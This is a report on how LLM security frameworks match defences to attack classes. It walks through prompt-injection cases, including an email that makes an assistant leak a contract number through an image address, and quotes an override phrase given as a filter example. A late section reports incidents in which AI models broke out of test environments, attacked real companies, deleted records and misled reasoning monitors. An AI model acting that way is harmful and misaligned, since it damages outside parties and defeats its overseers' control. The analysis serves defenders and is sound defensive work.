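# Gaps left when defences for language models are matched one to one with attack types

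## Attack classes, defences and what counts as a gap

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, or fragment of text. Companies build these models into search engines, office software, customer service and chatbots such as ChatGPT. The people who defend these products mostly work from an *attack taxonomy*, a list or tree that sorts attacks into named classes. Security guidance usually gives *controls* for each class in turn. A control is any measure that prevents, limits or detects an attack, such as a filter, a permission or a rate limit. It is unclear how this approach handles a threat that fits no class, fits two, or consists of several steps that each look harmless.

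### How the applications work

A developer who builds a product on a language model rarely changes the model itself. The developer writes instructions in ordinary language, called the system prompt, and the application places them before the user's input. The application often adds documents too. In retrieval-augmented generation, it searches a collection for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers.

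*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 studies of attacks and defences, distinguishes three kinds of product. In a chatbot, the user controls everything the model receives. In an integrated application, a program between the user and the model composes the query. The third kind, an *agent*, is a language model that can use tools, such as email, files or a command line, to carry out a task. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an agent as a loop in which software prompts the model, finds a function call in the output, runs it and puts the result into the next prompt.

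The "example assistant" in this report is an invented email assistant that reads incoming mail, searches its owner's private files, and displays links and images. Suppose the owner types, "What does Hartmann want from me?" The application sends the model the system prompt, the question and Hartmann's last three emails. The model outputs a request to search the files for "Hartmann contract". The application runs the search, adds the contract to the text and prompts the model again, and the model outputs an answer with a link. The model's input now contains text from at least four people: the developer, the owner, Hartmann and whoever drafted the contract.

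A language model receives instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens, with no separate channels, so anyone who can supply data can try to supply instructions. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security flaws in products built on language models to this lack of separation. They liken it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database and runs as a command.

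Prompt injection only partly resembles SQL injection, and David C calls the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A parameterised query prevents SQL injection by fixing in advance which part is data, so the database engine can never run that part as a command. A language model can't enforce such a boundary, because it predicts the next token from everything that came before. Developers can make an attack harder by wrapping untrusted text in tags or training the model to prioritise their own instructions, but David C thinks it quite possible that the problem will never be fully fixed.

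### The main classes of attack

*Prompt injection* is text that makes a model depart from its developer's intended instructions. The injection is direct when the attacker types it and indirect when it is in material the model reads, such as a CV in which a job applicant has hidden a line telling the recruiter's software to approve it. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its safety training is meant to prevent, for instance by using role-play or by writing the request in Morse code or a less common language.

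In *data poisoning*, the attacker plants or alters material the model learns from, for example by buying a lapsed web domain that a training set still points to. The model later misbehaves, sometimes only when a trigger phrase appears. *Data leakage* exposes private information, such as memorised training text, the system prompt or a file the application has given the model. In a *supply-chain compromise*, the attacker tampers with an outside component, such as a downloadable model or a plugin. *Resource exhaustion* makes a system slow, costly or unavailable, and can be caused by a single injected line that sets the model a long task before it answers.

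These six classes are based on different criteria. Prompt injection is a method, leakage is a result, and the supply chain is a place. In *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) note that "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" often refer to the same attack, with the first term describing the mechanism and the second the outcome. Statistics that treat the two as separate categories can therefore count the same attack twice.

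### Why each class gets a defence

Sorting attacks is still useful to defenders. NIST publishes a list of attacks, as do OWASP, a security community best known for its top-ten lists of software risks, and MITRE, whose ATLAS catalogue arranges attackers' goals and methods. Vassilev and colleagues say they want their taxonomy to give a fast-moving field a common language. In a talk on the same taxonomy, *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (2025), Vassilev gave more practical reasons for its numbered index. Engineers can cite an attack or a mitigation exactly, firms can build products that check compliance, and universities can plan courses around it. *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE* (2026), which describes a framework for improving attack detectors, uses a taxonomy to find the kinds of attack missing from its artificial data.

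The work may also be split between organisations, with one collecting the data, another training the model and a third building the application. Each needs to know which attacks it must defend against.

Once attacks are sorted into classes, it is natural to list defences beside them. Readers want to know what to do about each attack, and auditors want items to check off. The NIST taxonomy follows each main group of attacks with a passage on mitigations, and OWASP (2026) includes attack scenarios and mitigations with its ten risks. Matching defences to attacks works well when a fix removes the flaw that defines the class, as it did for SQL injection, which was one class with one proper fix. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults.

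*One-to-one pairing* is the arrangement in which each attack class has its own defence and each defence answers one class. Picture the classes in one column and the controls in another, with a line from each class to every control that reduces it. The pairing is one-to-one if every entry on both sides has exactly one line. For the example assistant, such a plan might look like this:

| Attack class | Its one control |
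|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A filter that looks for instructions in incoming mail |
| Jailbreak | Safety training that teaches the model to refuse |
| Data poisoning | A check of training data against the publisher's digital fingerprints |
| Data leakage | A scanner that looks for other people's private details in answers |
| Supply-chain compromise | A vulnerability scan of models and plugins |
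| Resource exhaustion | A limit on requests per user |

Each of these measures is sensible, but the links that researchers report are many-to-many: a threat has several controls, and a control bears on several threats. Moia and colleagues set 47 mitigation techniques against 11 attack strategies and marked every case in which a technique reduces a strategy's effect. Nearly all the techniques have at least two marks. Developer training is marked against all eleven strategies, while human approval of privileged operations is marked only against indirect prompts. More than twenty techniques are marked against indirect prompts. The marks come from the literature and the reviewers' judgement, and a mark can mean anything from a slight reduction to complete prevention, so developers cannot use the grid to decide which techniques to adopt. It does show that matching each attack with a single defence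 would leave out many of the reported links.

Attacks and harms also don't match one to one. In the guide by Kiribuchi and colleagues, prompt injection can lead to six of eleven kinds of impact, including leaks of internal data, corruption of that data and compromise of the whole system. NIST's index is sorted by the attacker's goal, so it lists prompt injection four times. Some of the six impacts also have other causes. For example, an attacker can get past a model's safeguards by prompt injection or by retraining the model on chosen examples, and a filter on prompts doesn't prevent the retraining.

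### Three kinds of gap

An *unlisted threat* is one that no category in the taxonomy describes. Suppose the owner of the example assistant asks whether any bills are due this week. The assistant misreads a date and answers no, and the owner pays a penalty. Nobody attacked anything, so none of the six classes applies and the plan has no control for it. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave out such failures because their subject is what adversaries do. A threat that is unlisted in one taxonomy may be listed in another. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives misinformation as one of the ten categories in OWASP's 2026 edition.

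Deliberate attacks can also go unlisted. *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE* sorts attack prompts into role play, objective manipulation, obfuscation and "other". The "other" category holds many tactics from real use that the taxonomy does not describe. That is reasonable in a study of how attack prompts work, but a defender cannot work out what to build from a row in a security plan labelled "other". Leftover items are not always gaps, though. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an audit of attack benchmarks, dropped 161 of 2,521 attack groups because they were not attacks or were out of scope.

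A *boundary case* fits two or more categories, so that responsibility for it is unclear. For example, a stranger emails the owner a price list that gives a false bank account for a real supplier, and the owner saves it among the private files. Two months later the owner asks where to send a payment, and the assistant retrieves the list and answers with the attacker's account number. Moia and colleagues class the poisoning of a retrieval collection as data infection, alongside the poisoning of training data, while Vassilev and colleagues class it as indirect prompt injection. In the plan above, the control for poisoning covers only training data, and the control for injection checks for instructions, which the price list doesn't contain. The people in charge of either control could reasonably believe that the others were handling it.

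A *combined attack* causes harm through several steps together, although each step may pass the control for its own category. This time the stranger's email reads like routine business. It asks that any summary show the sender's logo, loaded from a given web address with the current contract number added to the end "for reference". The filter passes the email because it contains no command to disregard anything. The assistant looks up the contract number in the private files, which is an ordinary search on its owner's behalf. The scanner passes the answer because the owner is allowed to see the contract number. To display the logo, the application then requests the image from the attacker's server, and that request includes the contract number.

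The last step is realistic. Vassilev and colleagues cite demonstrations in which an injected prompt made a model send private data to an address the attacker controlled, and they mention displaying images as another way to extract data. The case is awkward because the assistant is meant to read mail, search files and show images.

### Gaps and weak controls

A control that does its own job badly is a different problem from a gap. Suppose the filter blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions" and the attacker writes "disregard what you were told earlier". The list includes this attack class and the plan has a control for it, but the control fails. David C warns against such filters because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. A weak control needs to be replaced with a better one of the same kind, but that sort of replacement may do nothing to close a gap.

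One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the threat would still get through if every control did its intended job perfectly. The misread date and the price list both would. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that test computer systems by attacking them, gives similar examples. A guard that protects an agent's memory from injected text does not prevent an attack that works through a sequence of tool calls, and a monitor that watches tools while they run does not keep a poisoned add-on from arriving through the supply chain.

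The logo email is harder to judge. A filter that recognised every prompt injection would have stopped it at the first step, so a sceptic can say that this combined attack only exposes a weak filter. The sceptic would be right about this case if such a filter could be built, but on David C's account it probably can't. Some messages will get past, and stopping the attack then depends on the other controls, each of which, in the plan above, was designed to catch something else.

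### An older warning

Concern about matching defences to known attacks predates language models. In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005), Marcus Ranum, who had written a firewall product, criticised the habit of "enumerating badness", or listing known threats in order to block them. Ranum wrote that in the early days there were only about 15 well-known ways to break into a network, so a defender could think about each one and block it. Defenders were still doing this in 2005, when a typical antivirus package recognised more than 75,000 viruses and Ranum's own computer held about 30 legitimate programs. It clearly made more sense to list the programs allowed to run. A computer that runs only those 30 also blocks viruses that nobody has catalogued yet. Ranum called the opposite policy, under which anything may run unless a rule forbids it, "default permit".

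Ranum's argument applies only partly here. He was counting individual viruses, whereas a taxonomy lists classes, and a well-drawn class covers attacks that nobody has written yet. His argument therefore applies directly to phrase-blocking filters but much less to a list of ten risks. Nor can anyone list the legitimate emails as Ranum listed programs, because an assistant is useful for reading mail that nobody foresaw. A developer can list actions instead. David C relays a rule of this sort from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's own. Under that rule, the example assistant could search the private files while reading a stranger's email only if the stranger could search them too.

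## How closely the main frameworks pair defences with attacks

None of the main frameworks pairs attacks and defences strictly one to one. OWASP and NIST sort their guidance by attack and give several measures for each class. In the ATLAS catalogue, MITRE (2026) records 338 links between defences and attack techniques, with at least two links for every defence. The EU's AI Act names several attack classes and sets one general duty for all of them. The example assistant's plan, with a single control per class, therefore pairs defences with attacks more strictly than anything these bodies publish. Teams probably arrive at such a plan when they condense the guidance into a checklist.

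Sorting a guide by attack still affects what a defender sees. Someone who looks up prompt injection finds the measures listed for it, but has to work out alone that some of them also limit data leakage. A missing measure is even harder to notice, because nothing marks where it should be.

### OWASP's ten risks

The 2026 edition of the Top 10 for LLM Applications came out on 3 August 2026. It has the same ten categories as the 2025 edition in a new order, with one renamed.

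| Category | What it covers | 2026 number | 2025 number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Input that makes the model depart from the developer's intentions | LLM01 | LLM01 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Private data or secrets in the output | LLM02 | LLM02 |
| Excessive agency | More functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs | LLM03 | LLM06 |
| Supply chain | Compromised models, data or software from outside | LLM04 | LLM03 |
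| Data and model poisoning | Tampering with the model or with what it learns from | LLM05 | LLM04 |
| Unbounded consumption | Use without limits, which raises costs or blocks other users | LLM06 | LLM10 |
| Misinformation | False output that people rely on | LLM07 | LLM09 |
| Hidden context exposure (2025: system prompt leakage) | Text that the application gives the model but does not show the user | LLM08 | LLM07 |
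| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the searchable collections behind retrieval-augmented generation | LLM09 | LLM08 |
| Improper output handling | Passing the model's output to other software without checking it | LLM10 | LLM05 |

Each entry in the OWASP LLM Top 10 explains a risk, gives attack scenarios and lists mitigations. Real Python's reference entry, *OWASP LLM Top 10*, mentions guardrails among the mitigations. Cyber Security News describes the mitigations as layered, meaning that several are supposed to work together. The format gives each risk many defences, but it doesn't show how many risks each defence addresses.

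The 2025 edition lists seven measures against prompt injection, including filters on input and output, human approval of risky actions, and least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access it needs. Least privilege and human approval appear again under excessive agency. The pairing of defences with attacks is therefore many-to-many, although the layout presents ten separate lists.

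Several of the classes are also too broad for a single defence. For instance, prompt injection can come from legitimate users as well as attackers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The category therefore includes honest users who paste in the wrong document, which a filter for malicious commands is unlikely to catch.

The renamed category is also broader. "System prompt leakage" referred to the developer's own instructions, and a developer could avoid much of that risk by keeping passwords and other secrets out of them. "Hidden context" also fits retrieved documents and other text that the application supplies without showing it to the user. The developer of the example assistant can't keep all private material out of that text, because the assistant needs the contract to answer the question. Protecting that material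 takes several measures, such as limits on which files the assistant may open and where its answers may go.

The new order matters less for the pairing. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) notes that the top two risks are unchanged and that the ranking is still based mainly on a community vote. A low-ranked category can still be important for a given product. Improper output handling has dropped from fifth place to tenth, yet it is the category closest to the last step of the logo email, where the application loads an image from an address the model wrote.

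### Designing for a model that will be fooled

The 2026 guide breaks with one-to-one pairing more clearly in its advice than in its format. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* reports that OWASP now states that nobody can prevent prompt injection and that developers must design their systems assuming the model will be fooled. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* quotes the project's leaders making the same point. This position is close to David C's view that the flaw may never be fully fixed.

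For the example assistant, this means asking what happens after an email has fooled the model. Suppose the developer blocks the application from loading images from unknown addresses. The injection in the logo email still succeeds, and the model still writes an image address with the contract number in it, but no request reaches the attacker's server. The block is a control on output handling, and it would work equally well if the instruction came from a poisoned file or if the model produced the address by accident.

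So the main defence against prompt injection, the top-ranked risk, is now largely outside that risk's own category. A team that uses the category names as a checklist can write "input filter" beside prompt injection, tick the box and miss the most important advice. Teams have less excuse for this than before, since the guide has grown from 46 pages to 122 by Citadelo's count.

### OWASP's mapping and its separate list for agents

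An appendix to the 2026 guide maps each of the ten risks to other frameworks. Cyber Security News names eight:

- OWASP's own lists for agents and for data security in generative AI
- MITRE's ATLAS, its older ATT&CK catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, and CWE, a list of software weaknesses
- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the companion profile for generative AI
- the AI Controls Matrix of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body

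Five of these are mainly lists of risks, attacks or weaknesses, so for them the appendix mostly shows the name another list uses for the same problem. The Controls Matrix is a catalogue of controls, so its mapping links one risk to many possible measures. The mappings help an auditor who has to satisfy several standards at once, but they don't help much with unlisted threats because every row begins with one of the ten risks.

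OWASP covers agents in a second list. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* dates that list's first edition to 9 December 2025 and names goal hijacking, tool misuse, privilege abuse, memory poisoning and rogue agents among its risks. OWASP publishes the two lists on different schedules and intends readers to use them together. The software vendor Respan observes that many real incidents span both lists. The logo email, for example, begins with injected text and does its damage through a search and an image request. A company that gives one list to its model team and the other to its software team would need someone to follow that attack across both.

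### How MITRE's catalogue works

Cunningham and Dotter (2026) argue in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that traditional security models remain essential but do not fully capture the attack paths that AI opens. ATLAS is MITRE's attempt to describe those paths. Unlike OWASP's list, it has separate entries for attacks and defences.

A *tactic* in ATLAS is an attacker's goal at some stage, such as getting initial access or removing data. A *technique* is a way of achieving that goal, and many techniques have narrower sub-techniques. One technique can serve several tactics. For instance, an attacker who gets an agent to run a tool may be executing a command, gaining new permissions, or moving to another system. MITRE links each *mitigation*, its word for a control, to the techniques it reduces, with a short note explaining how.

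The July 2026 release has 16 tactics, 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques and 37 mitigations. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 26 mitigations for September 2025. In ten months, the combined number of techniques and sub-techniques rose by about 59 per cent, from 112 to 178, and the number of mitigations rose by about 42 per cent. Cunningham and Dotter report that releases are now monthly, so any count will soon be out of date.

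### Counting the links in ATLAS

Mitigations have between 2 and 33 links each, with a median of 7. AI Red Team, which means having one's own testers attack the system, has 33. MITRE added it in July 2026. Guardrails for generative AI, which check what goes into and comes out of a model, have 23. Two kinds of access control have 20 each.

Limiting queries can defend against several kinds of attack. In the example assistant's plan, a limit on requests per user is the only control for resource exhaustion. In ATLAS, the same measure has 16 links to attack techniques. It makes denial of service harder and also slows attackers who copy a model by collecting its answers or who improve an attack by trial and error.

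A query limit also gives only partial protection against resource exhaustion, because one request can set off many model calls. For this reason, MITRE has a separate mitigation that caps the time, computing power and number of tool calls a single task may use. This cap could stop a very long task set by a single injected line, whereas a query limit would not.

The table below counts the defences listed for each attack technique, including sub-techniques. The last column leaves out AI Red Team because testing finds weaknesses but other measures have to fix them.

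| | All mitigations | Without AI Red Team |
|---|---|---|
| Links in total | 338 | 305 |
| Techniques with no mitigation | 59 | 63 |
| Techniques with one mitigation | 40 | 42 |
| Techniques with two or more | 79 | 73 |

In ATLAS, AI Agent Tool Invocation, in which an attacker gets an agent to use its tools, has the most mitigations. Its 12 include guardrails, logging, narrower permissions and human approval. Forty techniques have only one mitigation, but each of those mitigations is also linked to other techniques, so ATLAS contains no one-to-one pairs.

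The nearest thing to a one-to-one pairing is Memory Hardening, which protects the notes an agent keeps between conversations. It links only to the poisoning of an agent's context and to the sub-technique for poisoning its memory. The only other mitigation linked to either is AI Red Team. A narrow defence makes sense because few attacks depend on stored memory.

MITRE links some measures only to the damage an attack can do. For example, it recommends restricting an agent's tools once untrusted data has entered its input. It gives prompt injection as the reason but does not link the measure to prompt injection. The measure's three links are to misusing tools, sending data out through them and destroying data through them. That seems right, because the restriction does not keep injected text out. But a defender who looks only at the prompt injection entry will not find one of the better measures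 for containing it.

### Techniques without a mitigation

A third of the techniques and sub-techniques, 59 of 178, have no mitigation. That sounds alarming, but the figure needs some sorting.

Twenty of the 59 techniques without a mitigation belong to reconnaissance or resource development, the stages in which an attacker gathers information, rents servers, builds tools or writes prompts. Most of this happens out of the defender's reach. Fourteen of the 59 are sub-techniques whose parent technique has mitigations, some of which plainly apply to the sub-technique too. If every sub-technique inherited its parent's mitigations, the number without one would fall from 59 to 45.

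Some mitigations that apply to indirect prompt injection are listed only under its parent technique. MITRE's general entry for prompt injection has seven mitigations: access control, guardrails, guidelines for the model, safety training, logging, validation of the data that passes between an agent's components, and red teaming. The sub-technique for indirect injection has only the last three. A reader who opens only that entry would miss guardrails, which by MITRE's own description include checking retrieved documents for malicious instructions.

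Other empty entries look more like real omissions. In tool poisoning, an attacker plants malicious content or behaviour in a tool that an agent uses. In MITRE's example, an email tool sends the requested message but silently blind-copies the attacker. The model does not have to follow any malicious instruction, so even a perfect filter for prompt injection would not help. MITRE marks the technique as "Realized", meaning that attackers have used it in practice, but lists no mitigation for it or any of its three sub-techniques.

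Defenders still have some options against tool poisoning. MITRE links vulnerability scanning to the publication of poisoned tools, and tight permissions would presumably limit what a poisoned tool could reach. The general entry dates from March 2026 and the three narrower ones from 31 July, so MITRE may not have added their links to defences yet. For now, an organisation that builds its plan from the links would have no defence listed for this attack.

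The logo email gives a more practical test. Four steps in it correspond to ATLAS techniques:

- The stranger's email gets into the model's input. This step has no mitigation.
- The model follows the request in the email. This is indirect prompt injection, with three mitigations.
- The assistant collects the contract number through its search tool. This step has five mitigations, mostly permissions and the separation of components.
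- The application displays an image and so sends the number to the attacker. ATLAS lists this as LLM Response Rendering, and it has no mitigation.

The gap at the last step is awkward because blocking images from unknown addresses is one of the simplest ways to stop the attack. Similar advice appears under a separate technique, data leakage from language models, which has five mitigations. In the red teaming note there, MITRE recommends trying to extract secrets through rendered output. A careful reader could connect the two entries, but MITRE has not linked them.

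### What the links can and cannot tell a defender

A link in ATLAS between a mitigation and an attack technique means that the mitigation can help against it. MITRE does not grade how much it helps, so a technique with one strong mitigation may pose less risk than one with six weak ones.

The total of 338 also overstates the number of separate judgements behind it. Five of the eight links for model guidelines have the same explanatory sentence, which is that guidelines can instruct the model to refuse unsafe inputs. The five techniques include prompt injection, jailbreaks and the misuse of tools, though it is far from obvious that a written guideline works equally well against all three. Many other links are listed once for a technique and repeated word for word for each of its sub-techniques.

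Another limit of ATLAS is that MITRE links each mitigation to individual techniques but never to a sequence of steps, although it records in the ATLAS case studies the order of an attacker's steps and which step led to which. A measure such as "an agent that has read a stranger's email may not open a web address containing private data" concerns two or more steps at once, and the closest a user of ATLAS can come to recording it is to attach it to each step separately.

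### NIST's taxonomy and the limits of mitigations

Vassilev and colleagues divide NIST's taxonomy into two parts. The part on predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast, covers poisoning, attacks on privacy, and attacks that alter an input to cause a wrong result. The part on generative AI covers supply-chain attacks, direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection. A passage on mitigations follows each group of attacks, so a reader finds a defence by first choosing an attack.

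The passages do not match defences to attacks one to one. For direct prompting attacks, Vassilev and colleagues list several defences for each stage at which a developer can apply them: during training, during evaluation and once the model is in use. A defence can also protect against only some of the attacks in a group. For example, differential privacy adds measured noise during training so that no single record has much effect on the model. This limits an attacker's ability to reconstruct a training record or tell whether it was in the data. It gives no guarantee against an attacker who copies the model by querying it, because it protects the data and not the model. A plan that pairs "differential privacy" with "privacy attacks" would hide this gap.

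Vassilev and colleagues warn that training a model to withstand altered inputs usually makes it less accurate on ordinary ones. They add that researchers have repeatedly broken defences that looked strong when they first appeared, so developers should test a defence against attackers who know how it works. They say no current measure fully protects against indirect prompt injection. They suggest that designers assume an injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted material, and that they consider using separate models with different permissions. OWASP's 2026 advice is much the same, so the two sources agree on the point that matters most for agents.

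### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes software for screening job applications. The example assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

The fifth paragraph requires these systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It then names some problems specific to AI:

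- data poisoning
- model poisoning, meaning tampering with components that someone else has already trained
- inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model

Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks of these kinds. Article 15 applies these duties to the attacks as a group, without assigning a particular measure to each class. European standards bodies are responsible for the technical detail.

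Article 15 does not mention prompt injection by name. A lawyer could treat the hidden line in the job applicant's CV as an input designed to make the model err, although that phrase comes from research on image classifiers and similar systems. The general duty to resist outside interference fits the case better. It would also cover many attacks that nobody has named yet, because it starts from the system and what must not happen to it. But this approach is vague, so an engineer cannot tell from Article 15 which control to build.

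The fourth paragraph requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether or not anyone caused them on purpose. It would cover a misread date like the example assistant's if the system were high-risk.

### Textbooks and courses

Two textbooks from 2024 organise some material by attack and some by defence. Steve Wilson's *The Developer's Playbook for Large Language Model Security* has a chapter on prompt injection that gives several defences, including rate limits, input filters and a cautious view of what to trust. Other chapters are organised around defence, such as one on system architecture and trust boundaries, the points where data passes between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust. John Sotiropoulos's *Adversarial AI Attacks, Mitigations, and Defense Strategies* covers attacks such as poisoning and evasion in turn,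 discusses defences along the way, and ends with a part on secure design.

HackerDNA's online tutorial follows a similar order. It first explains the ten OWASP risks one by one and shows how to test an application against the list. It then discusses dangerous combinations of abilities and why filtering fails.

This evidence is thin. Wilson and Sotiropoulos have both worked on OWASP's lists, and the tutorial is a guide to one of them, so we should expect some resemblance. Three tables of contents are also weak evidence about university courses or what students remember. They suggest that the attack usually comes first and that students then learn several defences against it. Design across categories gets its own chapter, often a late one that a hurried reader could skip.

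### Where each framework falls

In the table below, "one-to-many" means that each attack class has several defences of its own.

| Framework | How it connects attacks and defences | Position |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, 2026 | Several mitigations under each of ten risks, with advice to contain a fooled model | One-to-many in layout, partly many-to-many in content |
| MITRE ATLAS, July 2026 | 338 links between 37 mitigations and 119 of 178 techniques and sub-techniques | Many-to-many, with a third of the techniques unlinked |
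| NIST taxonomy, 2025 | A passage on mitigations after each group of attacks | One-to-many, with some defences covering several attacks |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | One set of duties for all the classes it names | Many-to-many, but without specific controls |
| Wilson and Sotiropoulos, 2024 | Chapters on attacks with several defences each, plus chapters on design | Mostly one-to-many |
| HackerDNA tutorial | Ten risks in turn, then combinations of abilities | Mostly one-to-many |

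## Threats that fit no category or more than one

MITRE describes all 16 tactics in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks, as things "the adversary" does. But in the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their own models had broken into real organisations during security tests, although no outside attacker had planned the break-ins.

### Break-ins without an attacker

The fullest account is *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Anthropic describes four cases involving its Claude models. All four began as capture-the-flag exercises, where a model must break into a target machine and retrieve secret text. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack.

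- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security vendor's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts after concluding that it was working in a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it recognised the mistake.
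- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

OpenAI, Meta and Google had similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions that several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment. CNN reported on the Meta case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported on the Google case in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

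For the victims, these were fairly ordinary attacks. A company that lost records could describe the break-in with ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue for conventional computer systems, by naming the model as the adversary. The organisation running the model has more trouble classifying the incident, because nobody had injected a prompt or poisoned its data. ATLAS contains advice that would have helped, such as restricting an agent's permissions, but lists it under attacks that did not happen.

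Anthropic traces the incidents to two faults in the models' behaviour. Their reasoning was biased, in that they tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were reckless, or willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. To study the biased reasoning, researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript after editing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs of a real environment made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

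The researchers also built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because a model that said it was in a simulation was correct.

### How far OWASP's categories cover the escapes

Excessive agency is the closest match. Respan says it covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, whatever made the model misbehave, so it doesn't require an attacker. The open connection also clearly gave more access than the exercises required, and Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. A developer who took this category seriously would have found the right control.

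Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a fifth case, which is harder to classify. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, but this time the testers had deliberately given it internet access. If the test needed the connection, it is odd to call the permission excessive, and the fault lies in what the model did with it. The testers could perhaps have allowed connections only to a few approved addresses. But then people would be judging the permission excessive only after something had gone wrong, which is not much use in a security plan.

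There is no agreed measure of how much agency is too much. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that restricting an AI system also limits its ability to find and repair its own security flaws. That argument is hard to apply to a model that is deleting a stranger's records, but it gives competent people a reason to disagree about whether the category applies to a given set of permissions.

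The incident also partly fits OWASP's misinformation category, which covers wrong or unsupported output that is credible enough to influence a person, an automated process or an agent's action. Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic later tested a set of monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, they missed the incident because the reasoning misled them into concluding that no real harm was taking place. Grounding output in authoritative sources, OWASP's usual remedy for misinformation, would probably have done little here because the model already had good evidence and discounted it.

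The remaining candidate is "rogue agents", an entry in OWASP's separate list for agents. That list covers models that can call tools and whose actions have downstream consequences, so the escapes belong there in principle. The name fits them poorly, however, because a rogue agent in ordinary English is one that has abandoned its assignment or turned on its operators. Anthropic found that the models kept trying to solve the exercise they had been given, did not coordinate with other agents and never tried to conceal what they had done. A monitor designed to detect agents with their own goals could easily miss one that pursues its assigned goal recklessly.

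So the escapes are an unlisted threat in ATLAS and a boundary case in OWASP.

### Jailbreak or prompt injection

Sources also disagree about how to categorise ordinary attacks. MITRE lists jailbreaks and prompt injection as separate techniques. OWASP has no category for jailbreaks, and in its guide *OWASP LLM top 10*, the security company Wiz treats them as the standard example of direct prompt injection.

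Under OWASP's broad definition, every jailbreak is a prompt injection, since it makes the model behave in a way the developer did not intend. But the logo email is a prompt injection without being a jailbreak, because safety training doesn't teach a model to refuse to display a logo, so there is no refusal to overcome. A team that equates prompt injection with jailbreaking will test its assistant with forbidden requests, and the assistant can pass all of these tests and still send out the contract number. This mistake seems to be common. Wiz reports that engineers usually have filters for direct injections, while indirect injections are the ones found in working products.

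### Harmful output or harmful action

Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...*, treats excessive agency as a matter of the tools and credentials a model can reach, unrelated to the model's output. This distinction works for a chatbot but less well for an agent, because all of an agent's actions begin as output, when the model writes a function call that other software runs.

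OWASP tries to keep the neighbouring categories separate. According to Respan, wrong output counts as misinformation, and unsafe use of output counts as improper output handling. In an example from Invicti, a developer's assistant reports a vulnerability that does not exist and files an urgent ticket about it, and an engineer spends three hours investigating. The false report is misinformation. The assistant can file urgent tickets without approval, which looks like excessive agency. The ticketing system accepts the report unchecked, which is arguably improper output handling.

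The team that chose the model, the team that set its permissions and the team that runs the ticketing system could each have prevented the wasted afternoon. This overlap is harmless as long as one of them acts, but it becomes a gap when each team reads its category narrowly and assumes the problem belongs to another.

OWASP has settled at least one such question. Its 2026 entry on improper output handling now explicitly covers programs that automatically fetch outside resources named in a model's output, which is how the logo email leaks the contract number. Image loading therefore reasonably falls to the person responsible for displaying the example assistant's answers.

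Other additions to the OWASP list fit more than one category. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from a Japanese IT company, quotes an example from the new prompt injection entry. An attacker plants text in a place that the organisation trusts but anyone can write to, such as a support ticket or a feedback form. A user's model reads the text and acts on it with the user's high-level credentials, copying code repositories or dumping databases that the attacker could not reach directly. The planted text is an injection, but the credentials determine how bad the damage is, and the advice on credentials is mainly under excessive agency. According to the column, OWASP also added a good deal about agents to the prompt injection entry and little to the excessive agency entry, although a reader going by the titles would expect the opposite.

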